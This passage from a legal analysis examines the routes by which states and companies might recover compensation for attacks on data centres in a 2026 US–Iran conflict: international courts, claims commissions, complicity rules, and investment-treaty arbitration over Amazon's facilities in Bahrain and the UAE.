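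Aceris Law cites the law professor Andreas Zimmermann, who replies that even a strike aimed only at a nuclear threat interferes with Iran's domestic choices about energy and defence. By the same reasoning, bombing a data centre would interfere with Iran's choices about computing. But almost any bombing disrupts some domestic policy, so under this argument the word "internal" would exclude very little.

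Iran probably has a stronger case over the 2026 war. The attackers killed its supreme leader, and President Trump told Iranians to "take over your government". These acts are much closer to what the ICJ described as unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's case, which was coercion over matters such as a country's choice of political system. To recover for a data centre, Iran would still have to link the strike on it to the attempt to change its government. Iran might manage that for a centre that ran public services, but the United States would describe one that helped the Revolutionary Guards aim missiles as an external threat.

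Iran could not rely on the UN Charter's ban on force. The United States argued in A-30 that the Tribunal may apply only specific provisions of the Accords, and the Tribunal's earlier decisions support that argument. The United States also argued that Iran's own wrongdoing should bar its claim, and it will probably argue this again.

### Thirty years in the queue

Case A-30 is still pending 30 years after Iran filed it. Doughty Street Chambers says the Tribunal is working through the cases between the two governments in order, so it is unlikely to reach A-34 soon. A decision in A-30 on whether paragraph 1 is binding would probably settle the point for A-34 too. Even a request for interim measures could take the Tribunal years, whereas the ICJ can issue an order within weeks.

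For now the claim is mainly useful to Iran in diplomacy, because it can offer to drop it as part of a settlement.

### Agreeing to go to court after the attack

If the attacking state gave no consent before the strike that covers the dispute, the struck state can still ask it to sign a special agreement. The agreement gives the attacking state a say in what the judges may decide and lets it bring its own complaints before them.

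Albania consented after the incident in the Corfu Channel case. In March 1948, on the day the Court rejected its objection to the case, Albania signed a special agreement with Britain. The two states asked the Court to decide whether Albania was responsible for the explosions that damaged British destroyers, and whether the Royal Navy had violated Albanian sovereignty, partly by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. In 1949 the Court held Albania responsible and found that the minesweeping had violated its sovereignty. It later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000. Albania had little to lose by signing, because it already faced a case and the agreement let it bring its own complaint.

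A state can instead file first and invite the other state to consent. Djibouti did this with France in January 2006, after a French judge refused to hand over the file on Bernard Borrel, a French magistrate found dead in Djibouti. France accepted in July, but only for the dispute described in the application and "strictly within the limits of the claims" made there. In 2008 the Court therefore refused to rule on arrest warrants that French judges had issued after Djibouti filed. On the claims it could hear, it found that France should have given reasons for refusing to share the file, and treated that finding as a sufficient remedy.

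A struck state that uses this procedure should therefore describe every strike and every kind of loss in its application, and say that the application also covers later attacks in the same campaign. The respondent may choose to accept only part of the claim, but it cannot easily narrow its consent afterwards.

Governments accused of using force have usually declined such invitations. In the 1950s, the United States brought cases over military aircraft against the Soviet Union, Hungary and Czechoslovakia. All three withheld consent, and the Court removed the cases from its list. France's dispute with Djibouti, by contrast, was about a legal file, and losing it did France little harm.

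### Eritrea and Ethiopia's claims commission

After a war, governments are more likely to set up a claims commission, a temporary body that decides many claims from one conflict. Eritrea and Ethiopia agreed to one in their peace treaty of December 2000, which ended a two-year border war. Each government appointed two of the five members, and those four chose the fifth, who served as president. The commission could hear claims by either government, or by either country's citizens and companies, for violations of international law connected with the war.

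In 2005 the commission found that Eritrea had broken the UN Charter's ban on force in May 1998 by attacking and occupying the town of Badme and other areas that Ethiopia was peacefully administering. Eritrea had objected that the peace treaty assigned questions about the war's origins to a different body, but the commission replied that the other body's role was to establish facts, not decide legal claims. It also rejected Eritrea's claim of self-defence, holding that small border clashes did not amount to an armed attack.

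The finding on force did not make Eritrea liable for the whole war. In its final awards of August 2009, the commission said Eritrea's action was not comparable to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and that Eritrea's liability should be narrower. It awarded about $174 million to Ethiopia and about $163.5 million to Eritrea, mostly for harm to civilians, prisoners and property. The difference in Ethiopia's favour was about $10.5 million.

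One claim especially relevant to AI facilities concerned a new power station at Hirgigo, near the port of Massawa, which Ethiopian aircraft bombed in May 2000. A majority of the commission held that the plant was a lawful military target, so Eritrea recovered nothing for it. An attacking state could make the same argument about a power station that supplies a data centre, even if both sides had accepted a commission's jurisdiction.

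### The UN commission for Kuwait

Iraq had far less choice. The Security Council's Resolution 687 of April 1991 set the ceasefire terms after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. It declared Iraq liable for direct losses caused by its invasion and created a fund to pay for them out of Iraqi oil revenue. Iraq accepted under protest, but as a UN member it was in any case bound to carry out the Council's decisions under Chapter VII of the Charter, which deals with threats to peace. Such a decision is much stronger than the recommendation the Council made in the Corfu Channel case.

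The Security Council had already decided that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was unlawful, so the UN Compensation Commission did not have to. The Commission's panels checked whether each loss was genuine, whether it resulted directly from the invasion and how much it was worth. Companies could claim through their governments, and losses from either side's military operations qualified. Under rules like these, the local owner of a bombed data centre could claim for repairs without needing an investment treaty.

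The commission received about 2.7 million claims totaling $352.5 billion. It awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants and made the last payment in January 2022, more than 30 years after the invasion.

The Council is unlikely to do this to a permanent member, since each can veto such a decision. The United States could block a commission on its own strikes against Iran. The Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours in Resolution 2817, but making Iran pay would require a further decision that neither Russia nor China vetoed.

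### A commission without the attacking state

Ukraine's supporters have begun setting up a compensation process without Russia's participation. In November 2022 the UN General Assembly recommended that states create a register of damage from the war, and the Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, set one up in May 2023. On 16 December 2025 more than 30 governments and the European Union signed a convention in The Hague to create an International Claims Commission for Ukraine. The commission is meant to review the claims in the register and decide how much compensation is due. The convention needed 25 ratifications and enough funding to take effect.

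The rule of consent still applies. Russia has not joined the convention, so the commission's awards do not bind it. Someone would have to persuade Russia to pay later or find the money elsewhere, perhaps in the Russian state assets that Western governments have frozen.

The Gulf states could set up a similar register without waiting for Iran. They have demanded full compensation but do not seem to have proposed a commission to award it. A register would still help them, because a data centre's owner may repair the building and discard ruined servers long before any tribunal exists. It could preserve engineers' reports, lists of lost data, repair bills and evidence about the drones.

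### Why an attacking state might agree

In 1981 Iran accepted a tribunal for American claims as part of a deal to recover its frozen assets. The United States transferred $1 billion of those assets into an account for paying awards against Iran, and Iran had to add money whenever the balance fell below $500 million. Iraq had lost a war and wanted the ceasefire. Eritrea and Ethiopia each had claims against the other, so each could hope to receive money as well as pay it.

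Iran and the United States now have similar things to bargain over. In August 2026 a senior Iranian official said that reopening the Strait of Hormuz depended partly on full compensation, the lifting of sanctions and the release of frozen assets. Just Security's *Iran’s Conditions for Reopening Hormuz* (2026) suggests that the two governments could settle the amount through negotiation, a dedicated claims commission or court proceedings, but any commission or court would need the consent of both. It adds that the states Iran unlawfully attacked are also entitled to reparation.

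The United States may prefer to pay without going before a tribunal. Its memorandum with Iran of 17 June 2026 included a plan for at least $300 billion in reconstruction, which the United States would develop with regional partners. Just Security distinguishes such aid from reparation because a government can give aid without admitting that it broke the law. Similarly, after a US warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, and Iran dropped its case at the ICJ.

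Fighting resumed on 7 July despite the memorandum. If the parties return to the memorandum, the Gulf states would need to get their claims into the negotiations before the United States releases Iran's frozen assets, because recovering frozen assets was Iran's main reason for accepting a tribunal in 1981. Iran would probably insist that any commission also hear its accusations that Gulf states helped the attackers.

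## Suing a state that helped the attacker

A state that cannot sue its attacker in an international court may still be able to sue an ally of the attacker that lent it a base, opened its airspace, shared intelligence or supplied parts. The United States, for example, no longer accepts the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, but Germany, Japan and Britain do, and all three host American forces. The struck state would need to show that the Court has jurisdiction over the ally. It would also have to overcome the Monetary Gold rule, under which the Court refuses to decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of an absent state.

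### When helping is unlawful

The general rule on complicity is Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but in 2007 the ICJ treated Article 16 as customary law. The Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* reproduces the text, which makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if the helper knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. An unlawful bombing meets the second condition because the ban on force binds every state.

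The helping state's knowledge is harder to prove. A host that clears a bomber for take-off on a particular raid knows what it is helping with, but one that has let a foreign air force use a base for decades may know nothing about a given mission. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must act "with a view to" facilitating the wrongful act, and lawyers disagree about whether that requires intention or only knowledge. Redaelli and Bultrini, in *Gulf States and Iran*, argue that states should not escape responsibility by denying bad intent when the wrongful acts are obvious. They also stress that the help must be connected directly enough to the act, and that hosting troops under an old treaty is different from agreeing to strike planning or providing logistics for specific operations.

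If a private company sold the attacker parts for its drones, the struck state would usually have to point to something the company's government did, such as granting an export licence. Even if the struck state won, it might not recover the whole cost of the data centre, since under the commentary a helping state is responsible only to the extent that its own conduct contributed to the wrong.

A state that lends its territory for an attack may itself commit aggression, rather than only assist it. The UN General Assembly's 1974 resolution *Definition of aggression* lists, as an act of aggression, letting another state use one's territory for aggression against a third state. This covers providing bases and probably airspace, but not supplying intelligence or parts. The resolution does not give any court jurisdiction.

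### Monetary Gold, East Timor and Nauru

In 1943 German forces took gold belonging to Albania's national bank from Rome. After the war, Britain, France and the United States had to decide who should get it. Britain wanted it because Albania had not paid the compensation that the ICJ ordered in the Corfu Channel case. Italy wanted it because Albania had nationalised the bank, which was largely Italian-owned. Italy sued the three powers at the ICJ, whose jurisdiction they had accepted, but Albania did not take part. In *Monetary Gold* (1954) the Court held that it could not decide Italy's claim without Albania's consent, because it would first have to decide whether Albania had wronged Italy, which would make Albania's legal interests "the very subject-matter of the decision".

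The Court applied the rule again in *East Timor* (1995). Indonesia had invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony, in 1975, and in 1989 Australia signed a treaty with Indonesia to exploit the oil and gas under the sea between East Timor and Australia. Portugal sued Australia because Indonesia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction. It said it was complaining only about Australia's own conduct. By 14 votes to 2, the Court held that it could not assess that conduct without deciding whether Indonesia could lawfully have made the treaty. Portugal pointed out that every state has a duty to respect a people's right to self-determination. The Court agreed but said that it still needed Indonesia's consent. It was also not persuaded that UN resolutions had already settled Indonesia's legal position.

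The Court had reached the opposite result in *Certain Phosphate Lands in Nauru* (1992). Australia, New Zealand and Britain had jointly administered the Pacific island of Nauru while phosphate mining stripped much of its land. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that the case could not proceed without the other two states. The Court rejected that objection by 9 votes to 4. A ruling against Australia might have implications for New Zealand and Britain, but the Court could reach it without making any finding about them. Australia settled in 1993 for A$107 million.

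Under the Nauru judgment, if two states bomb a data centre together, the struck state can sue whichever one has accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The Court took this approach in the Congo's case against Uganda, ruling on Uganda's part in fighting against Rwandan troops in the city of Kisangani although Rwanda was not a party to the case. But if one state drops the bombs and the other only lends a runway, the case looks more like *East Timor*, because lending a runway to an ally is normally lawful and becomes unlawful only if the bombing was. The Commission's commentary says that the Monetary Gold rule "may well apply" to claims under Article 16. The 1974 definition of aggression does not avoid the problem either, since the host commits aggression only if the state using its territory does.

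The struck state should therefore look for anything the ally did itself. If the ally's own tanker aircraft crossed the border, or its own hackers disabled the air defences, the Court could judge those acts without ruling on the bombing.

### Nicaragua's case against Germany

The ICJ may soon clarify how the rule applies to complicity. Nicaragua sued Germany on 1 March 2024 over its support for Israel's war in Gaza, relying on the optional clause and the Genocide Convention. It accuses Germany of failing to prevent genocide, helping Israel commit it, and failing to ensure respect for the law of war. Israel, which denies committing genocide, is not a party to the case. Nicaragua said Germany had approved more than €326 million of military exports to Israel in 2023, over ten times the 2022 figure. It asked the Court to order Germany to suspend military aid immediately.

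The Court refused Nicaragua's request on 30 April 2024 by 15 votes to 1. The only dissenter was Awn Al-Khasawneh, the judge Nicaragua had chosen for the case. The ICJ's *Alleged Breaches of Certain International Obligations* (2024) relies heavily on what Germany told the judges about its exports. Germany said the value of new licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and that 98 per cent of the licences granted since 7 October 2023 were for equipment other than "war weapons". The judges also refused Germany's request to drop the case, because they did not manifestly lack jurisdiction, and reminded Germany that it has obligations of its own when it supplies arms to a party to a conflict. The order does not discuss the Monetary Gold rule, which Germany had invoked.

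Germany filed preliminary objections in October 2025 and argued them in The Hague in September 2026. JURIST's *Germany denies breaching international obligations by supplying weapons to Israel* (2026) reports three of the objections.

- *No dispute.* Germany says it had no chance to respond before Nicaragua sued. Its lawyer Wordsworth (2024), in *The absence of prima facie jurisdiction*, had told the Court that Nicaragua filed 17 days after Germany received its diplomatic note. Nicaragua relies on that note and on press releases.
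- *Time limits.* Germany accepts only disputes about situations or facts after April 2008, and says the claims concern older situations. Nicaragua answers that Germany is confusing the background to the case with the claims themselves, according to Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), a briefing by an advocacy group.
- *The absent state.* Germany says the Court would have to judge Israel's conduct, which would set a "dangerous" precedent.

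The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. According to *Nicaragua Tells ICJ* (2026), an AP report in the Deccan Chronicle, a decision was expected by the end of the year. In *Nicaragua v. Germany*, Talmon (2025) predicted a decision in the first half of 2027 and, if the case continues, a final judgment around 2030.

### Can the Court judge only the ally's own breach?

Nicaragua says its case is about Germany's own duties. Portugal made a similar argument about Australia and lost, so Nicaragua needs to identify a duty that the Court can find Germany breached without first ruling on Israel's conduct.

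The law professor Adil Haque argues in the Just Security article *Nicaragua v. Germany* that the Court could rule against Germany without first ruling on Israel's responsibility. Individuals commit the crime of genocide, and states have a duty to stop them. In 2007 the Court found that Serbia had failed to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, even though the killers' acts were not attributable to any state. On this reasoning, the Court could find that Israeli officials committed genocide and that Germany failed to use its influence over them. Israel's responsibility would follow from those findings rather than being a premise of them. Haque concedes that an ordinary Article 16 claim requires a finding against Israel, and that the Court would at least have to postpone such a claim until it decides South Africa's genocide case against Israel.

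Wordsworth answers that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually happens, so the Court would have to find that genocide occurred. Haque's distinction is logically sound but may not persuade the judges, because states act through people. Once a court has found that soldiers on duty committed genocide, it has almost nothing left to decide about their government.

The argument is also harder to use after an attack on a data centre, because the Charter's ban on force applies to states, not individuals. The struck state would have to rely on the law of war instead. A commander who deliberately attacks a civilian building commits a war crime, and the Geneva Conventions oblige every state to "ensure respect" for their rules. The struck state could argue that the ally failed to restrain the attackers. But this claim would fail if the data centre was a lawful military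 target, even if the attack was an act of aggression.

A claimant may find it easier to rely on a duty that depends on risk. Germany told the Court that a state supplying arms to a conflict must first assess whether the recipient will misuse them. A government that licensed missile parts without any assessment would have broken that duty when it signed the licence, whatever the buyer did later. Wordsworth objects that even a finding of risk is a judgment on the absent state. The objection is fair when the parties disagree about how great the risk was, but much weaker when the ally never checked. But the claimant would probably get only a declaration, because it would have to show that the strike was unlawful to recover the cost of the building.

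A claimant could also rely on the Corfu Channel case, in which the Court held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines but did not decide who had laid them. The judges said that a government may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another country's rights. This could help after covert sabotage. If unidentified hackers ruined a data centre from servers in a country whose government knew about them and did nothing, the Court could rule against that government without naming the hackers' sponsor. After an open American air strike, the Court could not rule against a state that had helped without deciding whether the United States had acted lawfully.

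Other proposed exceptions would help Nicaragua more than a struck state. The University of Birmingham's *The indispensable party doctrine resurfaces in Nicaragua v Germany* notes that Italy wanted compensation from Albania, whereas Nicaragua wants nothing from Israel. A struck state, like Italy, has its own claim against the absent state. Völkerrechtsblog's *A Complex Relationship* argues that the rule cannot apply just because all states have an interest in a duty owed to everyone, since no state could then enforce such duties at the ICJ. But it accepts that an absent state accused of contributing to the breach may have a separate interest.

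The rule should not stop a case if the absent state has consented or if another body has already made the necessary finding. In 2023 the Court let Guyana's boundary case against Venezuela continue without Britain, the former colonial power, because Britain had consented by treaty. The Security Council could make the finding, as it did when it held Iraq liable for invading Kuwait. A Gulf state suing a supplier of Iran's drones could cite Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks, but after *East Timor* the judges would check carefully whether the resolution had decided that the attacks were illegal.

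Some scholars would abolish the rule. They argue that it conflicts with the Court's Statute, under which a judgment binds only the parties and a third state can ask to intervene. In *The Monetary Gold Principle*, d'Argent summarises this argument but finds it unpersuasive. Wordsworth adds that Israel could join the case as a party only if both Nicaragua and Germany consented, and that other governments would treat a ruling as a finding against Israel even if it did not bind Israel. The Court may well choose a middle course. Verfassungsblog (2024) notes that the Court has applied the rule with varying strictness, and that the rule stops only claims whose very subject is Israel's legal position. The judges could therefore dismiss the complicity claim and keep one about Germany's own precautions.

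### A US strike launched or relayed through Germany

Suppose an American drone destroyed a data centre in Switzerland, and its control signals passed through the US air base at Ramstein in south-west Germany. Nothing suggests this will happen, but Germany acknowledged in 2016 that the United States routes drone signals through Ramstein, and a treaty would let Switzerland sue Germany.

If Switzerland sued Germany under the European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes, Germany could not rely on the military exclusion in its optional clause declaration. Switzerland would then have to prove that Germany knew about this strike, not just about the relay station. This would be easier if the aircraft had taken off from Germany with German clearance. It would also be easier if Switzerland had already protested about an earlier strike and asked Germany to shut down the relay, because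 Germany could not then deny knowing that the next signal might be for another strike.

The Monetary Gold rule would probably still defeat the claim. The United States might say it was acting in self-defence. To hold Germany complicit, the Court would have to reject that defence when the United States was not a party to the case, which the rule does not allow. Switzerland would have a better chance with a narrower claim that Germany failed to take precautions.

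The rule does not bind German courts. In July 2025 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint about Ramstein air base by two Yemenis whose relatives had died in an American drone strike. It held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad if there is a sufficient link to Germany and a serious risk that another state is systematically violating international law. It rejected the complaint because it found that these conditions were not met.

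Iran could not use the optional clause to sue Germany over the reported bombing of data centres in Tehran, even if the United States had used Ramstein for the attack. Iran's own declaration covers only disputes about state immunity, and Germany could rely on that limit.

### Iran's claims against Jordan and the Gulf states

In November 2026 Hassan Abdolianpour, head of the Iranian judiciary's centre for lawyers, said that Jordan and several Gulf states faced claims in Iranian and international courts over their alleged part in the attacks on Iran. Israel National News, which reported the statement from the Iranian news agency Tasnim, did not name the international courts.

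American forces use Al Udeid air base in Qatar and Al Dhafra in the UAE, Bahrain hosts the US Fifth Fleet, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait also host American troops. Redaelli and Bultrini think that Article 16's conditions are easily met if these bases supported the war effort, because so many international lawyers had publicly condemned the campaign. This condemnation is better evidence of what the hosts knew after the bombing began than of what they knew on the first day. Redaelli and Bultrini accept that each host's responsibility depends on how closely its territory and facilities were tied to the operations. A government that had forbidden strikes from its bases would have a good defence.

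Iran has no obvious court in which to prove any of this. Neither Jordan nor the six Gulf monarchies accept the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal cannot hear claims against them. These states could agree to a claims commission after the war, but the Monetary Gold rule might prevent it from deciding Iran's claims. In *Larsen v. Hawaiian Kingdom* (2001), an arbitral tribunal applied the rule and refused to decide a dispute about Hawaii because it would have had to rule on the conduct of the United States. The rule would not be an obstacle if the United States also joined the commission. A ruling for Iran in Case A-34 might supply a prior finding about the strikes of June 2025, but not about those of 2026.

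Iran also uses its accusation to justify its own attacks on the Gulf states. Redaelli and Bultrini reject this defence when a host state has only supported American operations and no attack has come from its bases. In that case, Iran could demand compensation and an end to the support, and respond with measures such as suspending treaty obligations, but it could not use force. If the UAE got a case about the Amazon data centres to court, the judges could reject Iran's defence on that ground without deciding whether the American campaign was lawful.

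The claims in Iranian courts could also give the defendants grounds to sue Iran. One country's courts normally may not try another state for its military decisions, and Iran's declaration would cover a complaint that its courts had done so. If an Iranian court ordered Jordan to pay, Jordan could deposit a declaration limited to state immunity and sue Iran the next day, as Iran did with Canada. This would work only if Iran had not already withdrawn or changed its own declaration.

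## Investment treaties and foreign-owned data centres

A company cannot be a party to a case at the ICJ, but an investment treaty may let it take a government to arbitration in its own name. Under a typical treaty, two states each promise to protect investments made by the other's investors and consent in advance to arbitration with those investors. About 2,660 investment agreements were in force in April 2026, according to *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War*, a Leeds Beckett University blog post by the law lecturer Angelica Rutherford.

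A state's consent to arbitration under an investment treaty normally covers only investments in its own territory. Iran has not promised to protect investments in Bahrain, so if Amazon brought an investment claim over the strikes there, it would have to sue Bahrain and argue that Bahrain failed to take proper care to protect the data centre. A state that is attacked could therefore have to defend an arbitration over the attack while having no court in which to sue the attacker.

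### Amazon's position in Bahrain and the UAE

The United States and Bahrain signed an investment treaty in September 1999, and it took effect in May 2001. The U.S. Senate's *Bahrain Bilateral Investment Treaty* (2000) contains the text and the State Department's notes on each article. The treaty protects every kind of investment that an American company owns or controls "directly or indirectly", including through companies in third countries. Amazon's American parent company could therefore claim for its own loss even if a Bahraini subsidiary owned the building, which would avoid the problem of *Barcelona Traction*. The subsidiary could also claim in its own name if Americans owned or controlled it just before the strike.

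Amazon would have to wait 90 days after the dispute arose. If it had not already taken the dispute to Bahrain's courts, it could then go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body in Washington, or choose arbitration under United Nations rules. Bahrain could not refuse, because it consented in the treaty. It also could not reduce the claim on the ground that an insurer had already paid Amazon. Either government can end the treaty with a year's notice, but existing investments then keep their protection for another ten years. Bahrain therefore cannot quickly withdraw its consent, whereas many states can under the optional clause.

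Two of the three damaged sites were in the UAE, which has no investment treaty with the United States. The two countries signed a framework agreement on trade and investment in 2004, but Rutherford points out that it contains no protections for investors. Amazon would need some other consent to arbitration, such as a clause in a contract with the Emirati government. Hickey and colleagues note that a state body is bound by an arbitration clause in a contract it signs, although the company would still have to show that the contract included a commitment on security.

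Britain has had an investment treaty with the UAE since the early 1990s, so the British operator Pure DC might be able to bring a claim over its damaged facility there, even though Amazon could not bring one over its own.

### What Bahrain promised in wartime

Article 4 of the US–Bahrain treaty covers war losses. Under its first paragraph, if Bahrain takes any measure relating to such losses, it must treat American investments at least as well as Bahraini ones and those from third countries. For example, if it pays a local bank for a bombed office, it must treat Amazon no worse in a similar situation. Bahrain owes nothing under this paragraph if it pays nobody.

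The second paragraph requires compensation if Bahrain's own forces or authorities requisition the property, or if they destroy it and the destruction "was not required by the necessity of the situation". An Iranian drone strike fits neither case. If an interceptor fired by Bahrain fell on the data centre, the second case might apply, but Bahrain would answer that it had to shoot at incoming drones. If American forces based in Bahrain fired the interceptor, the paragraph probably would not apply, since they are not Bahrain's forces.

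Article 2 requires each state to give investments "full protection and security" at all times, and never to treat them worse than international law requires. Article 14, the security exception, lets a state apply measures "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The State Department's notes call these measures "self-judging", which means the state itself decides what is necessary, though each government expects the other to do so in good faith. Bahrain would have much more freedom under this wording than the United States had under its treaties with Iran and Nicaragua.

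### Does the war-loss clause rule out a claim for lack of care?

Rutherford concludes that Bahrain must compensate Amazon only if Bahrain caused or contributed to the damage, and that Amazon is mainly entitled to equal treatment. This is a fair reading of Article 4, but a host state can also be liable for breaking its promise of protection and security. Arbitrators held this in *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (1990), the first ICSID case brought solely under a treaty.

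In January 1987, during Sri Lanka's civil war, government forces launched an operation to retake an area from the Tamil Tigers, a separatist group. A shrimp farm there was destroyed and many of its staff were killed. Asian Agricultural Products (AAPL), a Hong Kong company that owned about 48 per cent of the business, claimed compensation under Britain's treaty with Sri Lanka, which then covered Hong Kong.

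AAPL first argued that "full protection and security" made Sri Lanka liable for any destruction, whoever caused it. The arbitrators rejected this. They found no case in which a tribunal had read such words as a guarantee, and if the host had to pay for every loss, the treaty's separate war-loss clause would have no purpose. They held that the host owed only reasonable care, measured by what a well-administered government would do. The ICJ later also required only reasonable care under similar words in the Iranian friendship treaty.

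AAPL also relied on the part of the war-loss clause about destruction by the government's own forces, but that argument failed too because neither side could prove who had destroyed the farm. The remaining paragraph, on equal treatment, didn't help AAPL because Sri Lanka had no established practice of compensating others. The case would have ended there on Rutherford's reasoning, but the arbitrators held that the duty of care continued to apply during the fighting and that Sri Lanka had breached it.

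The arbitrators based this on a meeting ten days before the operation. The farm's managing director had told the senior security officer in the area that the company would remove anyone the authorities suspected, and the officer had said he had no such concerns. They held that the government should have tried to get suspects off the farm peacefully before sending in troops. They also considered that the government's forces had sole control of the area at the time of the destruction. AAPL had asked for more than $8 million and received $460,000. It got nothing for goodwill or future profits because the farm had only just started exporting.

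The US–Bahrain treaty has a similar structure, so Amazon could make the same argument. Nothing in Article 4 expressly suspends the duty of protection, which applies "at all times". The two articles can also apply together, because Article 2 concerns the care a host takes before and during an attack, while the first paragraph of Article 4 concerns how it deals with the losses. Bahrain's best answer is that the two governments specifically considered war and promised only equal treatment when someone else causes the damage. That would be persuasive if Amazon were asking for a guarantee, but it is less persuasive against a claim that Bahrain was careless, because Article 4 would still apply where the host was careful.

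Amazon might also argue that the promise of equal treatment lets it borrow stronger protection from another treaty. In 2020 arbitrators allowed Turkish investors in Syria to borrow a war-loss clause from Italy's treaty with Syria that was not limited to harm caused by Syria. Amazon would first have to find a similarly broad clause in another of Bahrain's treaties. AAPL failed to borrow from Switzerland's treaty with Sri Lanka because the arbitrators did not think that treaty offered more protection. Bahrain could also argue that Article 4 covers only a "measure" it takes about war losses, and that a promise in another treaty is not such a measure.

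### Soldiers, looters and civil war

In ICSID's *American Manufacturing & Trading, Inc. v. Republic of Zaire* (1997), the host state was much more clearly at fault. Soldiers looted an American-owned battery factory and shops in Kinshasa in September 1991, and looters struck again in January 1993. Zaire did not deny the looting but argued that it had not discriminated, because it had compensated none of the other victims either. The arbitrators rejected this defence because Zaire owed the company a minimum standard of care and had taken "no measure whatever" to protect the property.

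The arbitrators added that it did not matter whether the looters were soldiers or ordinary burglars. But they seem to have gone too far in reading the war-loss clause as a duty to prevent the losses it mentions, since the relevant paragraph promised only equal treatment in compensation. Amazon would be safer relying on the duty of protection alone.

The company had asked for about $21.6 million, and the tribunal awarded $9 million. Heribert Golsong, one of the three arbitrators, agreed with the result but for different reasons. In *Statement of the individual opinion of Mr. Heribert Golsong* (1997), he argued that the looters had worn uniforms, used army trucks and taken the goods to their barracks, so the damage fell under the clause on destruction by the host state's own forces. Another arbitrator, Kéba Mbaye, thought the company should have received no more than $4 million.

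More recent awards come from Libya's civil war. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records that the Turkish construction company Cengiz claimed $302.6 million for its destroyed building sites. In November 2018 the arbitrators awarded Cengiz $51.2 million because Libya had breached its duty of full protection and security. *Revealed*, from the investment arbitration news service IAReporter, describes a "dual-faceted failure of state to provide basic security". Libya had to protect the sites from others and keep its own forces from harming them. The arbitrators viewed the claim for lost profits unfavourably.

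In *Strabag SE v. Libya*, a case brought by an Austrian construction company, Libya also argued that a war-loss clause replaces the treaty's other protections. The arbitrators rejected that argument, considered the other protections separately, and ruled for Strabag on liability.

An investor can lose its case even when a civil war has clearly disrupted its work. A joint venture including the Turkish company Tekfen evacuated its sites on a Libyan water project in 2011 and claimed $94.1 million. UNCTAD lists the case as decided in favour of Libya.

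| Case | What happened | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAPL v. Sri Lanka (1990) | Shrimp farm destroyed during an army operation | $8.1 million | $460,000 |
| AMT v. Zaire (1997) | Factory and shops looted, partly by soldiers | $21.6 million | $9 million |
| Cengiz v. Libya (2018) | Construction sites destroyed in civil war | $302.6 million | $51.2 million |
| Tekfen v. Libya | Sites evacuated and work suspended in civil war | $94.1 million | Nothing |

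These awards support a claim for lack of care during a war, but none concerns an attack by a foreign state. In the three cases the investors won, the host state's own forces had done some of the damage or had controlled the place where it happened. Bahrain did not control the drones, so Amazon would be asking arbitrators to go further than they did in any of these cases.

### What care could a host take against drones?

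Amazon would have to identify a precaution that Bahrain could reasonably have taken and show that it would have prevented at least some of the damage. This looks difficult for the strikes of 1 March, because the war had begun only the day before, Iran was firing at many targets, and no military had previously openly attacked a commercial data centre. A small country cannot put an air defence battery beside every important building, and the treaty does not entitle American property to protection ahead of hospitals or power stations.

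Claims over later attacks would be easier to argue because Bahrain had more warning. After the March strikes, Iranian news agencies published a list of dozens of facilities in the region, including data centres, as suitable targets. By early April, when the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain, the danger was obvious. If Bahrain had done nothing in the meantime, its position would begin to resemble Zaire's. But it would probably have met the standard if it had moved defences closer, warned the company and tried to shoot the drones down. Bahrain could cite its reported interception of the cruise missile in July as evidence that it was trying.

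Amazon would probably have a stronger claim if it focused on precautions less expensive than air defence. It could argue that Bahrain received intelligence about an attack and failed to pass it on, or refused the company permission to install nets or jamming equipment. It could also challenge how the fires were fought, since water caused some of the damage. There is no public evidence that Bahrain failed in any of these ways, but Amazon's lawyers would request records on all of them.

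Rules on where data must be kept could also matter. Abuwasel explains that governments increasingly require sensitive public-sector data to stay in the country, and that moving it abroad in an emergency may break those rules. If a host state knew that an attack was likely and still refused to let a cloud company copy its data to another country, the company could argue that the state had blocked the simplest precaution available. The claim would cover the company's own losses, such as refunds to customers, but the customers would need separate grounds to claim for theirs.

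The security exception would protect some of Bahrain's choices. If the government used its interceptors to defend a naval base instead of a data centre, it could say that it considered this necessary for its security, and the arbitrators could probably ask only whether it had acted in good faith. The exception would be less useful if an official forgot to pass on a warning, because nobody would have considered that omission necessary.

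After covert sabotage, the company would have to show what the host government knew. A government that had learned of malware in a data centre's cooling system and said nothing might be in breach. But Bahrain could argue, as some tribunals have held, that "protection and security" covers only physical violence, and the company would have to reply that ruined machines are physical damage.

### Does military computing change the host's duty?

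Iranian state media said the US military was using AI systems hosted by Amazon, including Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. Abuwasel compares this with a 1923 arbitration over British-owned telegraph cables that the US Navy cut during the Spanish-American War. The cable company's concessions required it to carry official Spanish messages. The tribunal held that cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war for which the United States owed no compensation. Abuwasel concludes that companies are very unlikely to succeed in claims against the states that attacked their data centres in 2026.

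That ruling would help an attacker that had hit a lawful military target, if a company ever brought the attacker before a tribunal. It would not be a defence to a claim against the host state, because Bahrain's duty of care does not depend on whether Iran was entitled to attack the building, just as Zaire's did not depend on who the looters were.

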